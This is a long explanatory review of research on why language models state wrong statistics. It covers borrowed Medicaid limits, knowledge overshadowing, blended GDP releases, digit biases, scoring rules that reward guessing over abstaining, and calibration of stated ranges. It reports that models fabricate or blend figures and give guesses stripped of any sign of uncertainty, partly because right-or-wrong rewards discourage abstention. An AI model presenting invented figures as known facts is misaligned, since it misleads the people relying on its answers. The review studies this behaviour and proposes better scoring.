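The experiment would need a check for guessing, since the text before a figure may narrow the possibilities. For example, 63.7% is easier to guess in a table that lists rates of 61.2%, 62.8% and 64.1% for neighbouring districts. The researchers could run the same test on similar tables published after the training text ended, where any success must come from guessing or calculation. Comparing figures that were in the training text with figures that were not would also help to interpret the Bank of England's probe. If the probe were equally accurate for both, it would be estimating the figures. If it were clearly more accurate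 for those in the training text, the model would probably have stored something about the figures themselves.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Calderon and colleagues designed their procedure so that others could apply it to different collections of text, though it would need changes to handle tables. The largest OLMo-2 model has 32 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 model of similar size had not encoded about a quarter of the Wikipedia facts. If OLMo-2 could complete the original text for rare statistics, larger models probably could too, but if it could not, the leading models might still have stored those statistics.

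## Where the wrong digits come from

Researchers have traced the wrong figures that models write to a similar place's figure, an older figure for the same place, a blend of figures from nearby periods, a national standard, and general tendencies in how models choose digits.

### Limits that belong to other states

Feng designed the Medicaid test so that only the name of the state changed from one question to the next. The three limits were the highest income at which a state covers pregnancy, the highest for infants under one, and the standard for parents, all as percentages of the federal poverty level in July 2025. Each model answered the 153 questions twice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 48% to 68% of their answers about pregnancy and infants right, but only 21% to 28% of those about parents.

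Feng counted an error only if a model gave the same wrong number both times. By that rule, Claude gave another state's current limit for 10 of the 153 questions, and GPT did so for 25. For example, GPT gave New York's 405% as New Mexico's limit for infants. Feng checked all the repeated errors for matches in a fixed order, and the table sorts them by the first match found.

| What the wrong number matches | Claude | GPT |
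|---|---|---|
| The state's own limit in an earlier year | 22 | 16 |
| A federal threshold (100%, 133% or 138%) | 8 | 6 |
| Another state's current limit | 10 | 25 |
| None of these | 11 | 15 |
| All repeated errors | 51 | 62 |

The order of the checks matters because the 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a wrong number for one state often matches another state's limit. Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma matches Iowa's current limit, but it also matches Oklahoma's 2018 limit and its 2022 limit with the five-point allowance added. Someone who checked only the other states' current limits would conclude that Claude had confused Oklahoma with Iowa. Many states set the parents' limit in dollars, and a fixed dollar amount becomes a smaller percentage as the poverty level rises, which leaves a series of old percentages for a model to learn.

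Claude's answer of 16% for parents in Indiana equals Texas's limit with the allowance. Feng did not count it as another state's value because it was also Indiana's own limit in 2022. Feng kept Claude's Indiana answer of 218% in the count because no Indiana record supports it and it equals Kentucky's limit, and also New York's without the allowance.

Feng repeated the count with progressively fuller records of the state in the question.

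| Matches with another state that remain after checking | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 37 | 47 |
| The state's other reporting convention, three earlier editions of the official data book, and federal thresholds | 16 | 32 |
| Every edition from 2018 to 2024 | 10 | 25 |
| Every other number in the state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

The careless count in the first row is 4.6 times the strictest one for Claude and 3.1 times for GPT. Even the strictest count may be slightly too high, because Feng did not check limits from before 2018.

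### Separating real sources from coincidence

A match is still weak evidence that the model drew on the matching record. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) estimated how many matches to expect by chance by replacing each wrong answer with nearby numbers, such as 217% or 219% for 218%. The published scores imply that about 26 of GPT's 68 repeated wrong answers would still have matched another state's limit after this change, while 47 of the original answers did. (The 68 include answers under the wrong convention, which the earlier study did not count as errors.) For Claude, about 27 of 62 would still have matched, while 37 of the original answers did. Both models therefore produce real limits more often than chance would predict, but chance would account for more than half of GPT's matches and nearly three quarters of Claude's.

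The connection with the state's own records is much stronger. Among Claude's repeated wrong answers, 77.4% matched some record of the state in the question, including its old limits, the other convention and its limits for other groups of people. When Feng shuffled Claude's answers among the states, only 19.0% matched. GPT, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern. These models have evidently learned a lot about each state and often attach a real figure to the wrong year or group. This fits a failure of recall better than an absence of stored information, and it means that many of these errors are not fabricated figures.

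Four less accurate models showed no such connection in the Medicaid answers. They got at most 3% of the questions right, and a single value made up between 54% and 75% of their repeated answers. Llama 3 8B's answers in the Bank of England study look similar, with the same few values given to many counties. None of Gemma 3 12B's 128 repeated wrong answers matched another state's current limit, so confusing one state's current limit with another's does not explain them.

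It is often impossible to tell where a single wrong answer came from. GPT gave Massachusetts's limit for pregnancy as 305%, but the true value is 205%. It may have copied the limit from Missouri or West Virginia, which both use 305%, or it may have just gotten the first digit wrong. Feng tested this problem by putting another state's limit into the prompt, and seven open models repeated that limit in most cases. Picking at random among the states with the repeated value would have identified the planted source only 59% of the time.

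Wrong answers about Norwegian law are much less likely to match outdated values. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for 880 amounts, percentages and age limits, each at a stated date, and compared the answers with the dated history of each provision. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right value in 46.7% of cases, an outdated one in 6.5% and some other wrong number in 46.4%. Of those 408 other numbers, 359 appear nowhere in the provision's recorded history. About one in eight of Claude's wrong numbers was outdated, compared with more than two in five of its repeated errors about Medicaid.

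The methods explain part of the contrast. Nicolaysen asked each question only once, so unstable answers stayed in the count. It also did not check whether a wrong value belonged to a different provision, and some recorded histories begin too late to include a provision's oldest values. The kind of number probably matters too. Opus 5.5 was right on 70.8% of the percentages but only 32.9% of the amounts in kroner, which tend to have more digits to get wrong. A wrong amount is also less likely than a wrong percentage to happen to match a real one.

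### How a common answer displaces a rare one

One proposed mechanism for borrowed values is *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a familiar part of a question determines the answer and a less familiar part has little effect. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers a question with two conditions as if it had only one. In a later example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote a paper whose title began with "Scaling Laws". It named Kaplan, who wrote a different and much better known paper on scaling laws. Similarly, a model asked for the literacy rate of district X might give the rate that most often follows the words "literacy rate" in its training text.

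Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on invented events, with questions about when each event happened. All the answers were years in the future, so the models could not have learned them before. The training data contained one kind of example 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as often as another. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common answer to a question about the rare case, divided by how often it answered correctly about the common case. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this rate rose from 45.7% when the common examples were 10 times as frequent as the rare ones to 70.5% when they were 100 times as frequent. Every rare answer was in the training data, so the errors did not come from missing facts.

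Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, then trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens and fitted a formula to the results:

R = α log(P / P<sub>c</sub>)

R is the same relative error rate, P is the number of common examples for each rare one, and α and P<sub>c</sub> are constants. Each tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate. The rate rises in the same way with the ratio of the question's length to the length of the part that distinguishes it. If a question about a state's income limit has 40 tokens and the state's name takes up one, that ratio is 40. Questions about statistics often combine a long shared description with a short place name.

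It is much less certain that overshadowing explains wrong statistics in large assistants. Feng tested for it by checking whether limits that a model knew for one state turned up unusually often as answers for others. Neither Claude nor GPT showed a significant effect, but only 35 states had a limit that no other state shared, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models overshadow more, whereas the Medicaid answers suggest the opposite. A single value made up 74.5% of the repeated answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.8% of those from Llama 3.3 70B. The two findings may be compatible, because every model in the training experiments had seen the rare answers, while a larger model may have learned more states' limits from ordinary text.

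### Blends of releases and quarters

Economic statistics have an extra source of confusion because agencies publish a first estimate and later revise it. In the Federal Reserve Board study *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly American figures going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the replies. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, with large misses counting for more.

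| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Growth in industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

Claude recalled unemployment and inflation well, especially after 1990. For GDP and industrial production, it followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings. The larger errors for early decades may reflect a shortage of text from before the internet, but the economy was also more volatile then, so equally imprecise recall would have produced larger errors. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found much better recall of GDP growth in GPT-4o, and Crane and colleagues suggest that the model or the prompt accounts for the difference.

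To look for mixing between releases, the researchers compared Claude's estimates of GDP growth from 1980 to 2019 with both the first published figure and the fully revised one. When they asked for the revised figure, the best weighted average put 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the first release. Suppose that growth was first reported as 2.0% and later revised to 3.0%. The estimate would be:

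0.59 × 3.0 + 0.41 × 2.0 = 2.6%

Neither release contains 2.6%. When the researchers asked for the first release instead, the weights were 0.66 on the first release and 0.34 on the revised figure. Claude therefore responded to the instruction but did not keep the two versions apart. Each estimate is an average of ten replies, which leaves some doubt about how this happens. Claude might write 2.6% each time, which would be a fabricated figure, or write 3.0% in six replies and 2.0% in four, which would be real figures under the wrong label. Mixing explains only part of the error, since Claude's estimates still differed from the weighted average by about 1.4 points.

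Crane and colleagues also tested whether Claude blends neighbouring quarters. They told it to ignore anything published about later quarters, then checked whether its errors were related to surprises in the next quarter's growth, measured as actual growth minus professional forecasts. A simple comparison found no relationship, but one appeared after they accounted for current and past growth and the forecast itself. From 1960 to 1989, an extra point of unexpected growth in the next quarter was associated with an estimate for the current quarter that was 0.27 points higher. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, the difference was 0.16 points. They consider this evidence of smoothing preliminary, partly because the forecasters may have overlooked information that Claude could use.

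A reply in Crane and colleagues' slides shows another way a value can arise. The researchers asked Claude for the first published estimate of GDP growth in the last quarter of 1945. Claude reasoned that the end of the war should have caused a moderate contraction, arrived at a range of −2% to −5%, and gave the midpoint, −3.5%. In the full reply, Claude calls this an estimate and explains its basis. But the study required a second model to extract only the number, which removed every sign that it was a guess.

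### Habits about digits

Some wrong values may owe less to any particular statistic than to how often digits occur in general. In many collections of real numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones, a regularity known as Benford's law. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is:

P(d) = log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers start with 1 and 4.6% start with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Jiandong Shao, Yao Lu and Jianfei Yang found that the digits in the OLMo-2 models' public training text have a distribution close to this law. They then looked for the same bias in what models write.

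Their test covered seven kinds of numerical reasoning, such as multiplication, solving an equation and continuing a sequence, with more than 1,000 problems of each kind. They chose the problems so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. An unbiased model would therefore use each digit about 10% of the time. All six open models they tested used small digits too often, and in Mistral 7B the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits. The bias was stronger at the point where an answer first went wrong. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to repeat the last number of a list, 8.26, but wrote the number before it, 1.81.

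The researchers traced the preference to units called neurons in the models' final layers that raise the probability of particular digits. To test whether these neurons cause errors, they switched off the 0.01% that most favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. The neurons influenced some errors, but switching them off hardly made the models more accurate. In Llama 2 7B, the share of 1s on one task fell from 16.3% to 11.2%, but accuracy rose by only 0.23 percentage points. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 cases, fell in four and never changed by more than 1.5 points. On one task, the intervention corrected 3.5% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers but raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points, so it must have turned about 2.3% of the answers from right to wrong.

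All of this evidence comes from calculation tasks, where the correct answer could be worked out from the problem. None required a model to recall a statistic. Benford's law also fits many statistics poorly. Literacy rates, for example, seldom begin with 1. A general preference for small digits could matter more for populations or amounts of money, which vary widely in size, or for the later digits of a rate, about which the model has the least information. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

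Other experiments suggest that the habit depends on what kind of number the question calls for. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open models give each whole number when asked for a random one. Before post-training, the models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict. Afterwards, they chose them at most 12% as often as chance would predict. In investment advice, however, models strongly prefer round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that 89% to 97% of the percentages GPT-5.4 models recommended were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. Numbers that aren't round look more random, and people usually divide their savings into round shares.

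### Why the values look right, and why there is a value at all

These sources tend to produce numbers that pass a casual check. A reader who doubts that Indiana's limit is 218% can find the same figure in a table of Medicaid limits, listed for Kentucky. A blend of two GDP releases falls between two figures that were each official at some time, and a rate invented from those of neighbouring districts is about the right size. Unround digits may also make a number more believable by suggesting that it was measured. Ansari cites an older experiment in which 28% of people asked to name a number in the twenties chose 27. The psychologists who ran it interpreted this as an attempt to look spontaneous. The false finding that Claude attributed to Illingworth's paper was also 27%, though a single case could easily be chance.

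The same sources explain much less about why a model gives a figure instead of saying that it has none, because most of the studies removed that choice. Feng required a percentage in a fixed format, and Nicolaysen asked for the value alone on the last line. Crane and colleagues at first received many ranges and many replies without an answer from Claude, so they added an instruction to give a single number even when unsure. Their results show which number Claude produces under that instruction.

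Overshadowing could partly explain why a model answers these questions. If a common value dominates, the model may give it a high probability, and the probabilities then don't show that the answer is a guess. That would fit the wrong limits that Claude and GPT repeated. It fits less well with the 35 Medicaid questions on which Claude's two answers differed, because no single value dominated there.

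Nicolaysen's second round of tests offers a more direct comparison, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists the same training cutoff for both models, August 2025, and they scored almost the same on the Norwegian questions, at 45.1% and 43.9%. For 36 values that took effect after the cutoff, Opus 4.5 failed to give a single readable number 30 times and Opus 4.6 only once. Nicolaysen's count includes badly formatted answers as well as refusals, but formatting alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Opus 4.5 failed to give a readable number for only 39 of 531 earlier values. Both models had old values and similar rules to draw digits from, but Opus 4.6 turned them into an answer more readily. That readiness depends on how developers train a model to respond when it is unsure.

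## The view that models guess because training rewards guessing

If a model never learned a district's literacy rate, or cannot recall it, that explains why its figure is wrong, but not why it gives a figure instead of saying that it does not know. Models with similar knowledge differ widely in how often they give a figure, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did on the county statistics in LocalBench.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models answer this readily because of how developers test them, and they compare the tests to a school exam. A student who is unsure of an answer does best to guess if a wrong answer loses no marks.

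### Why a guess beats an abstention

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of guessing right, its expected score is p when it guesses and 0 when it abstains, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. In a proof they call trivial, Kalai and colleagues show that some guess is always better than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

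The gain from guessing can be tiny. In the invented example of district X, the figure 63.7% had a 0.72% chance of being right. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would score about 7 points and write about 993 false figures. A model that always abstained would write no false figures but score zero, so a leaderboard that shows only accuracy would rank it lower.

In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

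| Reply | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But its error rate is 49 percentage points higher, because it answered almost every question while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered about half.

### Marking with a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for errors. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and an error −t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then:

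p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for this threshold, which does not match its own formula.) Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being right about one figure and a 90% chance of being right about another. Its expected scores for answering are:

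5% figure: 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.80

90% figure: 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60

The model should abstain on the 5% figure and give the 90% one. The table shows the same calculation for other thresholds. A threshold of zero is equivalent to ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 5% | Expected score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
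| 0.75 | 3 | −2.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.50 | 0.00 |

Under these rules, the ranking of the two OpenAI models would reverse. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 points per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini −51. At a threshold of 0.75, they would score −56 and −201, and a model that abstained on every question would outscore both. The prompts did not mention a penalty, though, and either model might have abstained more often if they had.

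A model can also raise its chance of being right by being less precise. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. For district X, "somewhere in the sixties" had a probability of 0.4, so at a threshold of 0.75 the model would have to give a wider range or abstain. Giving a range helps only if the marking accepts ranges, and LocalBench's 2% rule leaves little room for them.

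### Open rubrics

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues cite entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. Their main addition is an *open rubric*, a marking scheme written into the question. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

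If the penalty for errors is hidden, no single level of caution is best, because a bold model scores higher when errors carry no penalty and a cautious one does when each error loses 9 points. If the question states the penalty, one model can adjust its caution and do well under both rules. Kalai and colleagues call this ability *behavioural calibration*, and testers can check for it by seeing whether a model makes fewer errors as the penalty rises. The stated penalty can be arbitrary or even random, so developers don't need to agree on how harmful an error is, which depends on who is asking and why.

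"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues for open rubrics in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because special tests for hallucination have existed for years without changing much. According to the accompanying summary, one good test of this kind "has little effect against hundreds of traditional accuracy-based evals".

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten of the main benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how they treat abstention. Eight came from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

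The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. Kalai and colleagues infer from these instructions that an honest abstention may score below a fabricated figure, but they did not test this.

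Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this does not measure fabrication. A model that answered every question incorrectly and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

The survey is small and covers only prominent leaderboards. The full HELM suite contains hundreds of tests, and some accept "I don't know". Most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics or programming rather than recall of facts. These could encourage models to fabricate statistics only if a habit of guessing carries over to factual questions.

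### What a right-or-wrong reward does to abstention

Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, scores a model's replies and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so researchers can test the argument by using right-or-wrong marking as the reward. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on the correct answers without a reward, and tested the original models with an instruction to abstain when uncertain. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, in percent.

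| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning on answers | 30.1 | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on answers | 40.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |

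The reward eliminated abstention in both models, as the argument predicts, but it affected their errors differently. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions. After training it answered all of them, and both its correct answers and its errors increased. Llama had seldom abstained, so there were few abstentions to turn into errors, and its errors fell because it became much more accurate. A right-or-wrong reward therefore does not always produce more false answers, but it does make the model answer even when it has almost no chance of being right.

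The training method explains why abstention disappears. The model answers each question several times, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If one of eight replies is correct and scores 1, while four wrong answers and three abstentions score 0, the average is 0.125. Training then favours the correct reply and discourages the wrong answers and the abstentions equally. If all eight score 0, the model learns nothing from that question. An abstention can never score above average, and it scores below average whenever another reply is correct.

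Guesses at very obscure figures rarely succeed. If a model has a 0.72% chance of getting a figure right and makes eight attempts, all eight fail about 94% of the time, and the reward then doesn't change the model. The habit of answering such questions therefore probably comes mostly from easier questions, where guesses succeed more often.

Models can decline factual questions less often after training that contains only mathematics. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems with a right-or-wrong reward, then tested them on unanswerable questions. Every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. On mathematical word problems that lacked necessary information, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B declined 30% of the questions before the training and 8% afterwards.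 On factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, all four models declined less often after the training, at rates between 1% and 16%.

Unlike a request for an obscure statistic, these questions cannot be answered from any source. The scoring also counted only the exact words "I don't know" in a specified format, so it missed responses that explained the problem in other words. Still, the results suggest that a benchmark can affect how a model responds to questions about statistics even if it contains none.

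The same thing happens to models that search before they answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), agents trained with no reward for refusing declined only 0.3% or 1.2% of questions, depending on how the training began. This fits Kalai and colleagues' point that right-or-wrong marking still favours a guess when the search finds nothing.

Changing the reward can make models abstain again. When Song and colleagues made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those, three of the four models declined to answer at least 70% of the unanswerable questions in each test. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the size of the reward for abstaining controls how much accuracy a model loses in exchange for avoiding false answers.

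### Fabrication after training without rewards

The fine-tuned models in the table also stopped abstaining, although their training did not score replies. They only imitated examples in which every question had an answer. Training can therefore stop a model from abstaining without rewarding lucky guesses.

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found a much larger change of this kind, and their study concerned invented figures directly. They fine-tuned one version of Mistral 7B, an open model that already followed instructions, on about 1,000 artificial examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of risks. They trained a second version on the same examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. The original model and both new versions then summarised 240 passages, of which 80 came from real annual reports and the rest were artificial.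 Half the passages contained no amounts of money or other absolute quantities.

The table gives the share of summaries that a detection program flagged for stating an amount of money not found in the passage.

| Model | All passages | Passages without amounts | Passages with amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Also trained on concepts and calculations | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

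One passage reported that Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142% but gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial writing fabricated revenue of 1.3 billion dollars, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of 1,038 million dollars.

Many of the invented amounts recurred in summaries of unrelated passages. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries from the model trained on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the model with the extra training. Li and Liu call this template injection. They suggest the models learned that a financial summary should contain revenue, growth and cash flow, and supplied typical values when the passage had none. They did not trace the values to particular training examples.

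Two people checked a sample of the summaries. Where they agreed, the detection program had missed 1.1% of the summaries with invented amounts and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. In six of the seven false alarms, the original model had copied a real amount correctly. Its true rate of invented amounts is therefore probably close to zero, which would make the effect of fine-tuning larger than reported. The program also missed 46.6% of invented quantities without a currency sign. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives 98% where the results give 90.8%, and the original model's two subgroup rates average 6.3%, not 5.4%.

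Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations makes fabrication worse, but their evidence for this is weaker. The whole increase came from passages that contained amounts. On passages without amounts, the extra training slightly lowered the rate, from 96.7% to 90.0%. To check whether the quantity of training mattered, they also trained a version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, which invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries. But on artificial passages this version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, leaving less room for invented figures. Li and Liu accept that this repetition lowered the version's rate. It must therefore also affect the comparison with the 90.8%, which uses the same 64.6%, although they say it does not.

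The study used one small model and gave it every passage, so the results do not measure how fine-tuning affects closed-book answers. But they show that imitation alone can make a model more likely to guess.

Zorik Gekhman and others had raised a similar concern earlier in a 2024 study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which examined fine-tuning models on facts they did not learn in pretraining. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, hallucinations can decrease at first and then increase as training continues. This may be because each new fact teaches the model to state something its existing knowledge does not support.

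### Objections to the incentive argument

Developers usually run public benchmarks on finished or nearly finished models, and they choose the training rewards separately. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that the scores motivate developers to build models that guess, but they provide no evidence about how any company chose its rewards or decided which version to release. The reinforcement learning experiments tested the effect of a right-or-wrong reward on small open models, and they did not measure how often companies use one for factual questions.

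The SimpleQA results also show that developers can resist the pressure from leaderboards. OpenAI released a model that abstained on 52% of the questions even though most leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining. This is consistent with what Kalai and colleagues argue, which is that developers can reduce hallucinations and that better scoring would remove an obstacle to doing so.

Another objection is that people may prefer an answer regardless of how benchmarks are scored. Someone who wants a literacy rate may find a number more useful than "I don't know", and a company could lose customers if its assistant often declined to answer. Some post-training rewards come from human ratings of replies, and Song and colleagues suggest that the data behind these rewards may contain few refusals or give refusals no credit. If raters are the main cause of guessing, changing how benchmarks are scored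 would not be enough.

Training on human ratings can also reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can often recognise such claims, but they would have to look up a district's literacy rate to know that a figure of 63.7% is wrong. Ratings may therefore work less well against fabricated statistics, though none of these studies tested this.

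Models fabricate before they receive any reward, which is a further difficulty for this view. Even before the mathematical training, the four models that Song and colleagues tested declined on average no more than about a fifth of the unanswerable questions. Kalai and colleagues answer this with a two-part explanation. Their bound based on facts seen once explains why models make errors after pretraining, and incentives explain why post-training fails to remove them. On this account, rewards for guessing discourage models from replacing fabricated figures with abstentions, but do not cause the initial fabrication.

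A penalty for errors helps only if a model can tell figures that are 5% likely to be correct from those that are 90% likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that making this distinction takes much less computation than knowing the answers. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori. They add that the task is harder for a model that knows some Māori, because it has to judge how confident to be.

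## Whether a model can tell that it lacks a figure

If nothing in a model distinguished figures it has learned from figures it is making up, training could only make it more or less cautious about all figures. Researchers have looked for signs of this distinction in the confidence and ranges that models state, and in what models compute before they reply.

Recent models are fairly good at judging whether their own answers are right. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points for a human tester and 17 for the older Claude Sonnet 4. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. On the factual ones, three versions of Claude Opus gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer between 73% and 82%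 of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These percentages are rough, because each version got only 14 to 16 of about 250 questions wrong. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options, whereas a model asked for a literacy rate has to produce the figure itself.

### Scoring a range

A better test for numbers is to ask the model for a range that it is, say, 95% sure contains the true value. *Interval coverage* is the share of these ranges that contain it. If a model gives 95% ranges for 100 statistics, about 95 of the ranges should contain the true value.

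Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since a range from 0% to 100% contains every literacy rate. Researchers therefore also use the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972 and which charges for width as well as for misses:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true value)

L and U are the lower and upper ends of the range, and α is the chance of a miss that the stated confidence allows (0.05 for a 95% range). The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. Lower scores are better. At 95%, 2/α is 40, so each point by which a range misses adds as much to the score as 40 points of width.

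Suppose the true literacy rate of district X is 58%. Three possible 95% ranges would score as follows.

| Range | Width | Distance to 58% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% to 65% | 3 | 4 | 3 + 40 × 4 = 163 |
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The narrow range looks the most expert but scores worst, worse even than the useless one. The score also rewards honesty, as the confidence threshold of Kalai and colleagues does for single answers. Raising the upper end by a tenth of a point always adds 0.1 to the penalty, but removes 40 times as much if the truth lies above the range. This lowers the expected penalty only while the chance that the truth lies above the range is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range is a true 95% range, with 2.5% left out on each side.

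### Order-of-magnitude puzzles

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a benchmark called FermiEval from puzzles set for the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One puzzle asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the expected answer is 10<sup>13</sup>. All the answers are powers of ten, and the model gives its range as two powers, such as 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>. The test used 500 puzzles, and the main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model from xAI.

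The middle column of the table gives the coverage of the ranges that GPT-4o-mini stated.

| Confidence requested | Stated ranges | Ranges built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking the models for more certainty hardly changed how often their ranges contained the answer. On average across the models, ranges stated with 99% confidence contained it 65% of the time.

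Epstein and colleagues propose that a model works from truncated beliefs. On this account, it infers a full spread of possible answers, but in any one reply it uses only a slice of that spread, holding a share β of the probability. The slice falls in a different place each time. The model then gives a range that would be right if the slice were the whole spread. If the full spread is accurate, it follows that:

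coverage = β × (1 − α)

With β at 0.65, a 90% range would contain the answer 58.5% of the time and a 99% range 64.4%, which is nearly as flat as the measured results. If the account is right, asking for a 95% range many times should also recover the proper range, which would run from the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this follows from their assumption, but their experiments do not test it, so the account remains a hypothesis.

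The right-hand column of the table matters more for whether a model can tell that it lacks a figure. To obtain it, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for a single power of ten and recorded the probabilities of its most likely answers. They added these probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total passed the requested confidence, then took the lowest and highest powers included as the range. Coverage rose to between 85% and 90%. The model's probabilities therefore contained much of the uncertainty that its stated ranges left out. The interval score improved at the two higher confidence levels but worsened at 90%, from 27.9 to 33.3.

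### Correcting the ranges from outside

Epstein and colleagues also corrected the stated ranges with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs no access to the model's probabilities. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the model for ranges on n questions with known answers. FermiEval sets aside 500 for this.
2. For each question, work out how far the true answer y lies outside the range, as the larger of L − y and y − U. The result is negative if the range contains the answer.
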